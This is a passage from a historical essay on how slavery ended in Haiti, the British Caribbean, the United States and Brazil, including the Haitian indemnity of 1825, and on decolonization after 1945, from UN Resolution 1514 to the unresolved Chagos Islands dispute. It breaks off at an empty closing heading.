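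In Saint-Domingue, the French commanders concealed Bonaparte's intentions. When news arrived from Guadeloupe, black officers who had submitted to the French went back to war. Yellow fever killed most of the French army, and the rest lost the battle of Vertières on 18 November 1803. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804. Its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, then ordered the killing of most of the remaining French whites, between 3,000 and 5,000 people.

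Saint-Domingue fits the power-shift explanation more closely than any other case. The enslaved themselves forced the change. France lost an army and its most valuable colony, and it broke its own declared principle as soon as it thought it could. Most of the people in the colony at the time lived to be free, although twelve years of war probably killed more than 100,000 of them.

### The indemnity of 1825

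France recognised Haiti only in 1825. On 17 April King Charles X offered recognition if Haiti paid 150 million gold francs to the former owners of its land and people and halved its customs duties on French trade. Baron de Mackau took the terms to Haiti with fourteen warships and more than 500 cannon, and President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted them. The sum was twice what the United States had paid France for Louisiana, according to Marlene Daut, a Yale scholar of Haiti quoted by Al Jazeera.

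Haiti had to pay the indemnity in five yearly instalments of 30 million francs, each about six times its government's annual revenue. It borrowed the first instalment from French bankers, who kept 6 million francs of the loan. Haiti now owed both the indemnity to French planters and the loan to French banks, which historians call the double debt. Meanwhile the price of coffee, its main export, was falling, as KBC's *Joint commission to examine Haiti’s independence payment to France* recounts. Haiti soon stopped paying, and in 1838 France cut the total indemnity to 90 million francs.

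Haiti paid about 112 million francs in total, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Dette d'Haïti envers la France* (2026). This exceeds the reduced indemnity because it includes loan interest and charges. Most accounts date the last payment to 1947, though some give 1952.

Estimates of what the debt cost Haiti vary widely. *The New York Times* put the payments at $560 million in today's money. It estimated the loss to Haiti at about $21 billion if that money had stayed in the country and grown only as fast as the economy actually did, and at as much as $115 billion if Haiti without the debt had kept pace with its neighbours. The $560 million comes from payment records, while the larger figures depend on a guess about how Haiti would have developed.

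Amnesty International (2025) says that the indemnity was sixteen times Haiti's gross domestic product in 1826. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that a population of perhaps 700,000 produced about 13 francs' worth of goods per person per year, which a French labourer could earn in two weeks. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that the indemnity equalled a little over three years of national income, which is more plausible and still enormous.

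French authorities have said that Haitian leaders share the blame for what followed. Haiti's governments did tax peasants heavily and spend a great deal on the army, but the taxes went partly to pay the debt, and the army was partly a response to the threat from France.

### What France has done about the debt

In 2015 President François Hollande spoke of settling France's debt to Haiti, and his office then explained that he meant a moral debt. On 17 April 2025, the two-hundredth anniversary of the indemnity, President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that it had been an injustice. He announced a joint commission of French and Haitian historians to study the shared past and make recommendations to both governments. He did not directly address Haiti's demands for reparations (Nouvian and Corbet, 2025, *France says it was unjust to Haiti*).

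The commission had still published nothing in February 2026, and Odigène (2026), in *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission*, described unease over unequal funding and over differences with a separate Haitian committee on restitution. The commission's Haitian co-chair disputed parts of the newspaper's coverage. In November 2026 the report was still due "soon", according to *Toussaint Louverture fait son entrée dans les programmes scolaires français du collège* (2026), a statement by the Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage, which the French state supports.

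The French National Assembly has gone further than the president. In June 2025 it passed a resolution inviting the government to consider restitution. On 3 December 2026 it approved a bill that would set up a committee to assess "the sums owed by the French State to Haiti" and study ways of returning them. A second committee would examine the harm done by French slavery in general. The vote was 134 to none with 49 abstentions, according to *Esclavage* (2026), a report by the parliamentary television channel LCP.

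The bill was at its first reading and still had to go to the Senate. It creates no right to compensation (ABC Color, *Diputado de Martinica celebra resolución de propuesta de daños por esclavitud*, 2026). The Haitian prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, called the vote an important political signal that could not replace concrete measures (Diario Libre, *Haití aplaude resolución de Asamblea francesa sobre daños derivados de trata*, 2026).

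Deputies had agreed more easily in May 2026, when they voted 254 to none to repeal the Code noir, the royal edict of 1685 that classed enslaved people as movable property. Repeal cost nothing, since slavery had been illegal in French territory since 1848. When the bill on Haiti came before a committee in November, members of the right and far right abstained, which HeadTopics' *Francia evalúa reparación a Haití por deuda colonial* attributes to legal and budgetary objections. By the end of that first reading, France had returned none of the money.

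### The British Caribbean, 1831–1838

In 1823 British abolitionists turned from the slave trade to slavery itself. The government asked the colonial assemblies to make slavery less harsh, and the planters who sat in them mostly refused. Many enslaved people heard of the debate in Britain, and some believed that the king had already freed them.

Just after Christmas 1831, enslaved people in western Jamaica refused to go back to work. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved deacon in a Baptist church, had planned a strike for wages, but it turned into a revolt that drew as many as 60,000 of the island's 300,000 enslaved people. The rebels burned estates and killed about fourteen whites. Soldiers and militiamen killed some 200 people, and the courts executed more than 300 others, including Sharpe. White colonists then wrecked the chapels of the missionaries, whom they blamed for the revolt.

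The reprisals changed opinion in Britain. Missionaries who had lost their chapels returned home, addressed large meetings and gave evidence to Parliament. Many of their listeners were Dissenters, whose electoral influence had grown since the Reform Act of 1832. In 1833 campaigners sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions with well over a million signatures.

The British government first proposed to lend the planters £15 million and to make the enslaved work as unfree "apprentices" for twelve years. Abolitionists got the term halved, and the planters got the loan turned into a gift of £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. This came to about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people whom the Act covered, most of them in the Caribbean, and all of it went to their owners. In 2015, Britain finished repaying the debt it took on to fund the payments, as Actu Alt Plus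 notes.

Slavery legally ended on 1 August 1834, but only children under six became fully free. Field workers, now called apprentices, still owed their former owners up to forty-five hours of unpaid labour a week, and magistrates could send those who resisted to be flogged or to walk a treadmill. Antigua and Bermuda did not adopt apprenticeship. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker merchant, travelled to the West Indies, collected apprentices' testimony and started a new campaign in Britain. The colonial assemblies ended apprenticeship on 1 August 1838, two years early, partly because they feared what field workers would do when domestic servants, whose term was shorter, went free that day.

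Britain's payment was a real sacrifice, made while slavery still had powerful defenders. But taxpayers bore it, and the planters lost much less than the word "abolition" suggests, because they received cash and four more years of labour from people who had no say in the terms. Parliament accepted that slavery was wrong but still treated the enslaved as property whose owners deserved compensation.

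### The United States, 1861–1877

By 1860 almost four million people were enslaved in the United States. Their market value was greater than that of all the country's railways and factories together, and prices were still rising, so falling profits cannot explain why slavery ended there. Abolitionists had campaigned for thirty years, but in the North they were a minority and often an unpopular one. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading, but he said he would not touch it where it already existed.

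Eleven slave states left the Union rather than accept Abraham Lincoln as president, and war began in April 1861. In May three enslaved men escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Its commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them because the enemy had been using their labour, and he kept them as "contraband of war". Hundreds more soon followed. Congress passed laws that freed enslaved people who escaped from rebel owners to Union lines. In April 1862 it abolished slavery in Washington, D.C., and paid loyal owners up to $300 for each person freed.

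In August 1862 Lincoln wrote publicly that he would save the Union without freeing any slave if he could. He had already drafted an order to free the slaves in rebel territory and was waiting for a military victory to issue it. The Emancipation Proclamation took effect on 1 January 1863. It did not apply to the slave states that had stayed loyal, but it opened the army to black men, and about 180,000 served. Lincoln later said that the Union could not win without them. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865, without compensation to owners.

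Historians disagree about who did most to bring about emancipation in the United States. In *Black Reconstruction* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois described the flight from the plantations as a general strike that transferred labour from the South to the North. James McPherson answered that slaves could escape only because Union armies were near, and that Lincoln's refusal to compromise kept those armies fighting. Ira Berlin, who edited a large collection of wartime documents, was closer to Du Bois, arguing that fugitives forced officers and then politicians to settle the question of slavery, which they had hoped to avoid. These arguments are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because the war gave enslaved people the chance to escape and their escapes helped make emancipation a Union war aim.

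Some 360,000 Union soldiers died in the Civil War. Most Union soldiers had enlisted to preserve the country, so these deaths are weak evidence of how much the North was willing to sacrifice for the enslaved, and its actions after 1865 are better evidence.

In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside coastal land in the Southeast for freed families, in plots of up to forty acres. About 40,000 people had settled on it by June. President Andrew Johnson returned most of the land to its former owners before the end of the year. Congress then overrode Johnson, put the South under military rule, and secured constitutional amendments that promised equal protection of the laws and barred racial tests for voting. As many as 2,000 black men held public office during Reconstruction.

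White Southerners fought the Reconstruction governments with fraud and murder, and Northern voters grew tired of paying for troops. In 1877 the last federal soldiers stopped guarding Southern state governments. Southern states then segregated public life and used literacy tests and poll taxes to exclude black voters. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The federal government did not effectively enforce the right to vote in the South until 1965.

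The North never went back on abolition, which suggests that opposition to slavery had become settled. Its concern for the freed people was weaker. Their rights lasted only as long as the federal government was willing to defend them with soldiers, so the moral circle grew and then partly shrank.

### Brazil, 1871–1888

Brazil took more captives than any other country in the Americas and was the last to abolish slavery. After it stopped importing them in 1850, planters in the coffee regions bought enslaved people from the poorer north-east. A law of 1871 freed all children born to enslaved mothers from then on, but the mothers' owners could keep them at work until the age of twenty-one, so slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

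A national abolitionist movement formed in Brazil around 1880. Its leaders included Joaquim Nabuco, a politician from a landowning family, and José do Patrocínio, a journalist whose mother had been enslaved. In 1881 boatmen in the north-eastern province of Ceará refused to carry slaves to ships bound for the south, and in 1884 the province abolished slavery.

From 1886 enslaved people fled the coffee plantations of São Paulo, at first in small groups and then in hundreds. Activists led by Antônio Bento, a lawyer, sent agents onto the estates to encourage them, hid them on trains and guided thousands to a settlement near the port of Santos. In October 1887 army officers asked Princess Isabel, regent while her father, the emperor, was in Europe, not to use soldiers to catch runaways. Many planters began to free their workers on condition that they stayed for the harvest, and lobbied for subsidised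 immigration from Italy.

On 13 May 1888 Princess Isabel signed a law of two short articles that ended slavery in Brazil without compensating anyone. The previous year's count had recorded about 720,000 enslaved people, less than half the number in 1872.

The abolition movement and the escapes it encouraged caused much of the fall in slave prices that an economic explanation would treat as a cause of abolition. Pedro Carvalho de Mello, an economic historian, compared the price of buying a slave with the cost of hiring one. In the 1880s purchase prices collapsed while hire rates held up. Slaves' work was therefore still worth as much as before, and buyers evidently expected abolition to destroy their investment.

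By the time the law of 1888 abolished slavery in Brazil, most planters could no longer enforce it. But those in the older coffee districts near Rio de Janeiro, who had few immigrants to replace their workers, lost heavily. Many withdrew their support from the monarchy, and the army overthrew it in 1889. The freed people received no land or schooling. Most could not read, and Brazil denied illiterate people the vote until 1985.

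### Campaigners and the enslaved

Eric Williams argued that by 1833 the choice facing Britain was "emancipation from above, or emancipation from below", meaning that enslaved people would soon free themselves if Parliament did not free them. The Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques took nearly the opposite view in *Who Abolished Slavery?* (2010), which includes replies from other scholars. He argued that revolts had been common for centuries without threatening slavery as an institution, and that, outside Saint-Domingue, slavery ended only where people in the ruling country had turned against it.

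Jamaica's two great revolts, seventy years apart, allow a rough test of whether revolt alone could end slavery. In 1760 enslaved people led by Tacky rose and killed about sixty whites. The colonists put down the revolt, killed some 400 people, and passed harsher laws. Nobody in Parliament proposed abolition. The revolt of 1831 was also defeated, but Parliament passed an abolition law within twenty months. The largest change between the two revolts was in Britain, where a mass movement now took the rebels' side and many of its members could vote. Marques is right that revolt alone had not been enough.

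Campaigning alone had a poor record too. The Friends of the Blacks had achieved nothing by 1791, and British abolitionists spent the eight years after 1823 on reforms the planters ignored. Resistance made delay dangerous and gave campaigners facts they could use. Seymour Drescher argues that British audiences could see the Jamaican rebels of 1831 as ill-treated workers because the rebels mostly spared white lives, while many people remembered Saint-Domingue as a massacre.

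In Brazil the two kinds of pressure almost merged, since activists organised escapes and the runaways gave the movement its leverage. Robert Toplin's *The Abolition of Slavery in Brazil* (1972) stresses the runaways and the fear of disorder they caused. The sociologist Angela Alonso puts more weight on the movement, which she says tried public persuasion, then elections, then illegal action. This order matters for the convergence argument because persuasion won over much of the urban public and some of the army, but few planters gave way until their workers were leaving.

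### What freedom came too late to repair

Most people enslaved in the Americas died before slavery ended there. The table compares SlaveVoyages' estimate of the number of captives landed with the number of people enslaved shortly before abolition.

| Place | Captives landed | Enslaved people near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue | about 770,000 | about 500,000 (1791) |
| British Caribbean | about 2.3 million | about 665,000 (1834) |
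| United States | about 390,000 | about 4 million (1860) |
| Brazil | about 4.9 million | about 720,000 (1887) |

The last column omits people who had gained their freedom and includes many born in the Americas, so it is not a count of survivors. In Brazil, free people of African descent far outnumbered the enslaved by 1872. For the Caribbean sugar colonies, however, the gap mostly reflects early death. Jamaica's enslaved population fell from about 350,000 when Britain closed the slave trade to about 310,000 when Parliament abolished slavery. People died because of that twenty-seven-year delay, and those who survived it lost four more years to apprenticeship.

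In the United States the enslaved population grew, but traders had sold or marched about a million people from the older states to the cotton frontier. For decades after 1865, freed people placed newspaper notices seeking parents, children and spouses they had last seen at a sale. Most of the searchers probably never found their relatives. In Brazil the finance minister, Rui Barbosa, ordered officials in 1890 to burn the treasury's slavery records, apparently to stop former owners from claiming compensation. The burning also destroyed evidence that descendants might have used to trace their families.

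Governments could have repaired other losses at the time by giving freed people land, wages for past work, or the vote. Jamaican planters kept the best estates, and the United States took back most of the land that Sherman had distributed. In Brazil, the black engineer and abolitionist André Rebouças wanted to divide the great estates among freed people, but parliament ended slavery without doing so. Haitians got land because they had won the war, but later paid for it. Their payment is the only large loss in these four histories that still has a known amount, a known payer and a state that could receive repayment.

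## Decolonization after 1945

Decolonization was the process by which colonies became independent, or took another status that their people chose, mostly between 1945 and 1975. Many of these colonies were founded after slavery was outlawed. Britain and France conquered large parts of Africa after freeing the enslaved people in their empires, and officials often justified the conquests as a way to stop African slave trading. Europeans could oppose slavery and still support governing millions of Africans without their consent.

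### The scale and the timing

In 1945 about 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived under colonial rule, according to the United Nations. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since then. The UN still counts 17 territories as non-self-governing, and fewer than two million people live in them.

The Philippines became independent in 1946, India and Pakistan in 1947, Burma and Ceylon in 1948, and Indonesia in 1949. Seventeen African countries followed in 1960 alone, and Portugal gave up its African colonies in 1974–75. In *Decolonization* (2017), Jansen and Osterhammel call the three decades after 1945 the decisive phase, though they trace the movement back to unrest after the First World War.

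Most of the people who gained independence did so before 1960, although most of the new states date from 1960 or later. In December 1960 the American representative at the UN counted 34 countries, with over 775 million people, that had become independent since 1946. His total is higher than the 750 million of 1945, probably because populations had grown. The Soviet government put the number still under colonial rule at more than 100 million. On these figures, nearly nine in ten people in the combined total already lived in independent countries. *Decolonization remains high on agenda of international community* (1988) seems to give only a little over 80 million people for the 60 or so territories that became independent afterwards, compared with about 390 million in undivided India alone.

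### Resolution 1514

On 23 September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the UN General Assembly to take up the end of colonialism. *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, a chapter of the UN's yearbook, describes the debate. The Soviet Union proposed a declaration demanding immediate independence for every colony. Britain's representative answered that some 500 million people had left British rule since 1939, while the Soviet Union had forcibly absorbed all or part of six countries with 22 million people. But he accepted that colonialism, in the sense of the permanent subjection of one people to another, was an "out-of-date political relationship".

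Cambodia then introduced a rival text, which 43 Asian and African states eventually sponsored. Tunisia's representative said the sponsors did not want the question to become part of the struggle between East and West. The Assembly adopted this text as Resolution 1514, in which it called the subjection of peoples to foreign rule a denial of fundamental human rights. It affirmed that all peoples have a right to self-determination, meaning that they may freely choose their political status. It also said that a lack of political or economic preparation should never serve as a pretext for delay, and it called for immediate steps to transfer power. In the sixth paragraph, it rejected any attempt to break up a country's territory.

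The Assembly adopted the resolution on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all of them governed other peoples. The Assembly rejected both the Soviet draft and a Soviet amendment that would have set a deadline for independence at the end of 1961. American delegates had expected to vote in favour, but President Dwight Eisenhower told them to abstain after the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, appealed to him. Zelma George, a black member of the American delegation, stood and applauded the result.

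No government voted against the UN's 1960 declaration on colonial independence, not even Portugal's or South Africa's. This is good evidence that attitudes had changed, but weaker evidence of why. The UN grew from 51 members in 1945 to 99 by the end of 1960, and many of the new members were former colonies. Their votes helped make anticolonialism the majority view, so the change in the norm was partly a result of earlier independence.

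### Six explanations

Some historians stress how weak the colonial rulers were after the war. In 1941–42 Japan had overrun Malaya, Burma, the Dutch East Indies and the Philippines within months, which destroyed the belief that Europeans and Americans could not be beaten there. Britain ended the war owing India alone about £1.3 billion for supplies and services. Japan had ruled more than 200 million people across thirteen present-day countries, according to CFR Education's *Contemporary History Post-1945*, and gave up its claims to that empire in a 1951 peace treaty.

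A weakened empire could still survive if its subjects obeyed, but after 1945 fewer of them did. In the Gold Coast (now Ghana), Kwame Nkrumah's party won the 1951 election while he was in prison for organising strikes, and the British governor released him to lead the government. In Vietnam, nationalists defeated a French army at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954, and an armed revolt began in Algeria six months later.

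The United States and the Soviet Union pressed for decolonization selectively. In 1956 the United States made Britain abandon its invasion of Egypt by refusing to support the pound. Yet by 1954 it was paying for most of France's war in Vietnam, because the nationalists there were communists. The Soviet Union armed several anticolonial movements while keeping control of eastern Europe.

Other scholars think that colonies were no longer profitable. In 1956 Raymond Cartier, a French journalist, argued that money spent on Africa would do more good in France. The next year Macmillan asked officials for something like a profit and loss account of each British colony. The officials found the economic arguments for leaving and staying about even. If they were right, Britain had little economic reason either to fight for its colonies or to hurry out of them.

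The remaining explanation is that colonial rule became morally unacceptable to the rulers' own citizens as well as to the colonized. After 1945, hardly any government defended foreign rule as a permanent good. The convergence argument depends on this cause having been strong, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other five because they were all present at once.

### Strang, Gartzke and Rohner, and Crawford

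The sociologist David Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, used event-history analysis to study the breakdown of the Western overseas empires across almost five centuries. The method estimates how likely a colony is to become independent at each moment, given that it has not yet done so. If colonies became independent because they gradually matured, older colonies should have left at a higher rate than younger ones. Strang found virtually no difference by age, but the rate varied greatly from one historical period to another. He inferred that the main causes lay outside the individual colony, including the presence of a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial argument, and the spread of independence from one colony to the next.

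Strang also found that colonial powers with broader citizenship at home were more prone to decolonization, a finding he restates in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (2012), a chapter first printed in 1994. As voting and welfare rights grew in Europe, the gap between citizens and colonial subjects widened. Colonial nationalists then demanded the same rights in the rulers' own terms. Governments would not make them full citizens, but found it awkward to crush movements modelled on Western ones.

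This comes close to Singer's idea that inconsistency makes people uncomfortable, but Strang did not measure discomfort. Part of the effect came through colonial legislatures, which gave the colonized leverage by letting them voice claims. In *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* (1992), he contrasted the British, French and American empires, which ended through tension between theory and practice, with the Spanish and Portuguese empires, which dissolved under outside pressure. If he is right, the principle influenced only rulers who already held it.

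Gartzke and Rohner, in *The political economy of imperialism, decolonization, and development*, ask whether powerful countries have become "kinder and gentler" or whether the logic of empire has changed, and they answer with a theory of incentives. New technology lets a state conquer cheaply, but its military advantage fades as others catch up, and rising wages make soldiers and administrators more expensive. Economic development also lowers the return from seizing land and minerals, because rich economies can buy what they need. The theory explains why weak states cannot expand and strong ones no longer want to. It implies that restraint would end if conquest became profitable again.

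The political scientist Neta Crawford gave moral argument the largest role. In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), she traced ethical arguments about colonial rule over five hundred years, from the Spanish conquest of the Americas to disputes over southern Africa in the twentieth century. She identified the beliefs each argument relied on, examined which arguments won, and asked whether institutions and conduct then changed to match. She concluded that critics first made practices such as slavery and forced labour seem abnormal, and then made colonialism itself seem illegitimate. The League of Nations and later the UN wrote part of this new view into their supervision systems, so colonial powers had to justify what they had once taken for granted.

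Crawford's long time span is a strength because it shows clearly that the arguments came before most of the withdrawals. But critics of empire had made good arguments since the sixteenth century without ending it, so something else must explain why these arguments succeeded after 1945. *Rethinking the End of Empire* credits less admirable actors, namely self-interested local elites and the great powers that dealt with them.

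### Five tests

The death tolls in the five cases are disputed, and there is no reliable count of African dead in the Portuguese colonies. Identifying the deciding event in each case means judging when the ruling country stopped aiming to stay.

| Case | Deaths | Deciding event |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1947 | 200,000 to 2 million in the violence of partition | Britain's announcement in February 1947 that it would leave |
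| Indonesia, 1945–49 | about 100,000 Indonesians and 5,000 Dutch soldiers | American pressure after the Dutch offensive of December 1948 |
| Kenya, 1952–63 | officially about 11,500 rebels; perhaps 50,000 excess deaths | killings at the Hola camp in March 1959 |
| Algeria, 1954–62 | 250,000 to 400,000 Algerians in many historians' estimates, 1.5 million in the Algerian state's; about 25,000 French soldiers | President de Gaulle's offer of self-determination in September 1959 |
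| Portuguese colonies, 1961–75 | about 9,000 Portuguese soldiers and at least tens of thousands of Africans | the Lisbon coup of 25 April 1974 |

British weakness and the nationalist movement both contributed to Indian independence. In March 1942, weeks after losing Singapore to Japan, Britain offered India self-government after the war. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, rejected the offer and demanded that Britain leave at once. The authorities jailed its leaders and, by their own count, killed about a thousand protesters. In February 1946 some 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied, and the viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned London that Britain could not hold on much beyond the spring of 1948. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, had favoured Indian self-government for years, which probably made him readier to leave, but he set a date only once Britain was losing the means to stay.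 Britain then left ten months early and published the border between India and Pakistan two days after independence, during massacres that it did little to stop.

The Dutch wanted to keep Indonesia because they thought it was profitable. The Dutch economists Jan Tinbergen and J. B. D. Derksen had calculated that the colony accounted for about 14 per cent of the Netherlands' national income before the war. Nationalists declared independence two days after Japan announced its surrender in August 1945, and the Dutch launched large offensives against them in 1947 and 1948. The United States tolerated the first offensive, but in September 1948 the Indonesian government crushed a communist rising, which made it a useful ally. After the second offensive, Washington suspended the reconstruction aid earmarked for the colony, and senators moved to cut off aid to the Netherlands itself. This pressure,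 which the United States applied mainly for its own reasons, forced the Dutch to transfer sovereignty in December 1949.

Kenya offers better evidence of conscience. By the end of 1956 British forces had defeated the rebels, mostly members of the Kikuyu people who had lost land to white settlers, and had hanged more than a thousand of them. Victory did not settle the matter. On 3 March 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp beat eleven prisoners to death, and the authorities at first blamed the drinking water. Enoch Powell, a Conservative politician, told the House of Commons that Britain could not keep one standard for Africa and another for home. Within a year the government had called a conference that accepted majority rule. Iain Macleod, the colonial secretary who chaired it, later defended his speed on the ground that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. So ministers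 also feared another revolt. (The British government paid some survivors of torture half a century later.)

France treated Algeria as part of its territory, and about a million settlers lived there among nine million Muslims. It sent more than 400,000 soldiers, used torture on a large scale, and moved some two million villagers, many into camps. By 1960 the army had broken most of the rebel units inside the country, but the war had brought down one French constitution and was dividing the army. That December, huge crowds in Algiers demanded independence and, according to the United Nations review of Charter practice, the General Assembly invoked self-determination in a resolution on Algeria. French voters approved self-determination by about three to one in January 1961. Algeria was still valuable to France when it left. France had struck oil in the Sahara in 1956, and the peace terms of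 1962 let it keep its oil interests and nuclear test sites there for some years.

Portugal was the poorest of these colonial powers and the last to leave. Its dictatorship had no voters to satisfy, and it fought in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique for over a decade, spending around 40 per cent of the state budget on the wars. Angola's economy was growing fast at the time, and the colony was producing oil. Army officers who could see no way to win then overthrew the government in Lisbon, and within nineteen months all the African colonies were independent. The Portuguese case fits the armed-revolt explanation best. It also fits Strang's contrast, since a regime that rested on popular consent would probably have faced the question of independence earlier.

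These five cases support the power-shift explanation. Indonesia, Algeria and Angola were still valuable, or their rulers thought so, but they had become harder to hold, so the explanation cannot simply be that colonies became unprofitable. Moral argument had most effect where a colony was already hard to hold. It determined how long a government would go on killing for an aim it might still have achieved, which mattered a great deal in Kenya and Algeria.

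Colonies whose people could not have fought for independence are a harder test of the power-shift explanation. Britain's representative told the Assembly in 1960 that 29 of its territories had fewer than a million inhabitants each, and 14 of them fewer than 100,000. Several became independent. Tuvalu, a group of Pacific islands with about 8,000 people, did so in 1978 after a peaceful vote. No revolt forced Britain out, and a changed norm is part of the reason it left. But Tuvalu was worth little to Britain, so Britain lost almost nothing by leaving. In French West Africa, France could also keep much of what it valued. When Guinea voted for immediate independence in 1958, French officials left at once and took equipment and files with them. Most of its neighbours became independent two years later on friendlier terms and continued to use a currency that France backed.

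### The limit in Resolution 1541

A day after Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly approved Resolution 1541. *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960), as it was titled, set rules for deciding which territories counted as colonies. The UN Charter required states to report on territories that did not yet govern themselves. Under Principle IV, a territory was presumed to qualify if it was "geographically separate" from the country administering it and its people were ethnically or culturally distinct. Other evidence, such as an arbitrary position of subordination, could be considered only if the territory met that test. Principle VI allowed three outcomes: independence, free association with an independent state, or integration into one. Integration required complete equality and a free, informed vote.

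The rule was useful against Portugal, which had renamed its colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951 and then claimed that it had no colonies to report on. Angola was both separate and distinct from Portugal, whatever Portuguese law called it.

But the same words left out peoples who lived inside the state that had colonized them. The Navajo in the United States, the Cree in Canada and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia were as distinct from their rulers as Angolans were, but no ocean lay between them. In the early 1950s Belgium had argued, mainly to deflect criticism of its rule in the Congo, that the reporting duty should also cover such peoples. Latin American governments, which would have had to report on their own indigenous populations, opposed the idea. Resolution 1514's guarantee of existing territory also ruled out independence for an indigenous nation, since that would have broken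 up a country.

The division closely follows population.

| Place | Approximate share of colonized peoples in the population |
|---|---|
| India, 1941 | over 99 per cent |
| Kenya, 1962 | 97 per cent |
| Algeria, 1954 | 90 per cent |
| New Zealand, 1961 | 7 per cent |
| Canada, 1961 | 1 per cent |
| Australia, 1961 | 1 per cent |
| United States, 1960 | 0.3 per cent |

Independence went to settlers where they had become the majority. Canada, Australia and New Zealand became self-governing as settler states, and their indigenous peoples gained no state of their own. Hawaii came off the UN's list of non-self-governing territories in 1959, after a vote in which its people could choose only between becoming an American state and remaining a territory. Native Hawaiians were by then a minority there. The white minorities that ruled Rhodesia and South Africa eventually had to accept majority rule,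 in 1980 and 1994 respectively.

A defender of the convergence argument could reply that the principle was majority rule, and that most Algerians wanted independence while most Australians did not want to leave Australia. That is a genuine principle, but it makes a people's claim depend on how many of them survived colonization. Disease, war and the loss of land had reduced the indigenous population of the United States from several million before European contact to about 240,000 in 1900. If as large a share of Kenyans had died and settlers had replaced them, majority rule would have given Kenya to the settlers. The peoples who had suffered most were therefore the least able to benefit from the new norm. Courts later recognised some indigenous land rights, but only within the states that had taken the land.

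### The Chagos Islands

The Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean was home to a weak people on land that strong states badly wanted. The islanders descended mostly from enslaved Africans whom French planters had brought there. Infobae's *Por qué el Reino Unido resolvió entregar las Islas Chagos a Mauricio* (2026) recounts that Britain governed the islands as a dependency of Mauritius until 1965, when it separated them from the rest of the colony and paid Mauritius £3 million. Britain then gave the United States the use of the largest island, Diego Garcia, for a military base, in return for cheaper nuclear missiles. The General Assembly had asked Britain in December 1965 not to divide Mauritius. Britain ignored the request, and Mauritius became independent in 1968 without the islands.

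Between 1968 and 1973 British officials removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands. Infobae puts the number at about 1,360, while other accounts give 1,500 to 2,000. Officials stopped islanders who had travelled to Mauritius from coming home, let supplies run down and then shipped out everyone who was left. They also had the islanders' dogs killed. In a note from 1966 a British diplomat called the islanders "some few Tarzans or Men Fridays". Britain was a democracy with a free press, and its government had accepted in principle that colonial rule must end, but it still expelled a whole people, largely in secret, when it had much to gain and they had no means of resisting.

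The Chagos islanders sued in British courts. They won the right to return to the outer islands in 2000, lost it in 2004 when the government used royal powers to override the ruling, and lost in the highest court in 2008 by three votes to two. Mauritius had more success because it could act as a state. On 25 February 2019 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The opinion did not bind Britain, but the UN General Assembly endorsed it that May by 116 votes to 6, and an international tribunal on the law of the sea relied on it in 2021.

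The treaty that Britain and Mauritius signed on 22 May 2025 recognises Mauritian sovereignty over all the Chagos Islands and lets Britain run the base on Diego Garcia for 99 years. Britain would pay an average of £101 million a year, which the government valued at £3.4 billion in present terms. According to E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025), Britain would also put £40 million into a trust fund for the islanders, and Mauritius could resettle people on any island except Diego Garcia. British ministers defended the treaty mostly on grounds of security, saying that further legal rulings could endanger the base's satellite communications and deter contractors. The decolonization norm thus influenced Britain by making the old arrangement legally risky. The same ministers also admitted that Britain had wronged the islanders.

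The islanders did not sign the treaty. Bertrice Pompe, a British citizen born on Diego Garcia, won a court order on the ground that the deal excluded them. The order delayed the ceremony by a few hours, but a judge lifted it the same day (TRT World, *'Completing decolonisation': Mauritius gets back control of Chagos Islands from UK*).

The treaty has not come into force, and the bill to implement it never passed Parliament. Donald Trump, the American president, backed the treaty in 2025 but turned against it in January 2026. The Institute for Security Studies, in *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), links the change to a quarrel with Britain over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States use Diego Garcia for attacks on Iran. Melley (2026) reports in *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands* that Trump called the treaty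 a "terrible deal" again in September, and that Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, said Britain could not go ahead without American support.

On 4 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister in July, and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan for the Chagos Archipelago by the end of the year (The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026)). Burnham has suggested borrowing from a new agreement on Greenland, which gives the United States military rights while Denmark keeps sovereignty. A source close to the Chagos case objected that nobody disputes Denmark's sovereignty, whereas international law gives the islands to Mauritius (allAfrica's *S'inspirer du Groenland, une fausse bonne idée* (2026)). Ramgoolam told his parliament on 17 November that Mauritius was considering every option under international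 law (allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026)). Ten days later his foreign minister, Dhananjay Ramful, said that without a plan in December Mauritius would choose another course of action (ANI's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026)). By then, more than fifty years after Britain expelled the islanders, many of them had died in exile.

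### Who pressed, who paid and what was left to save

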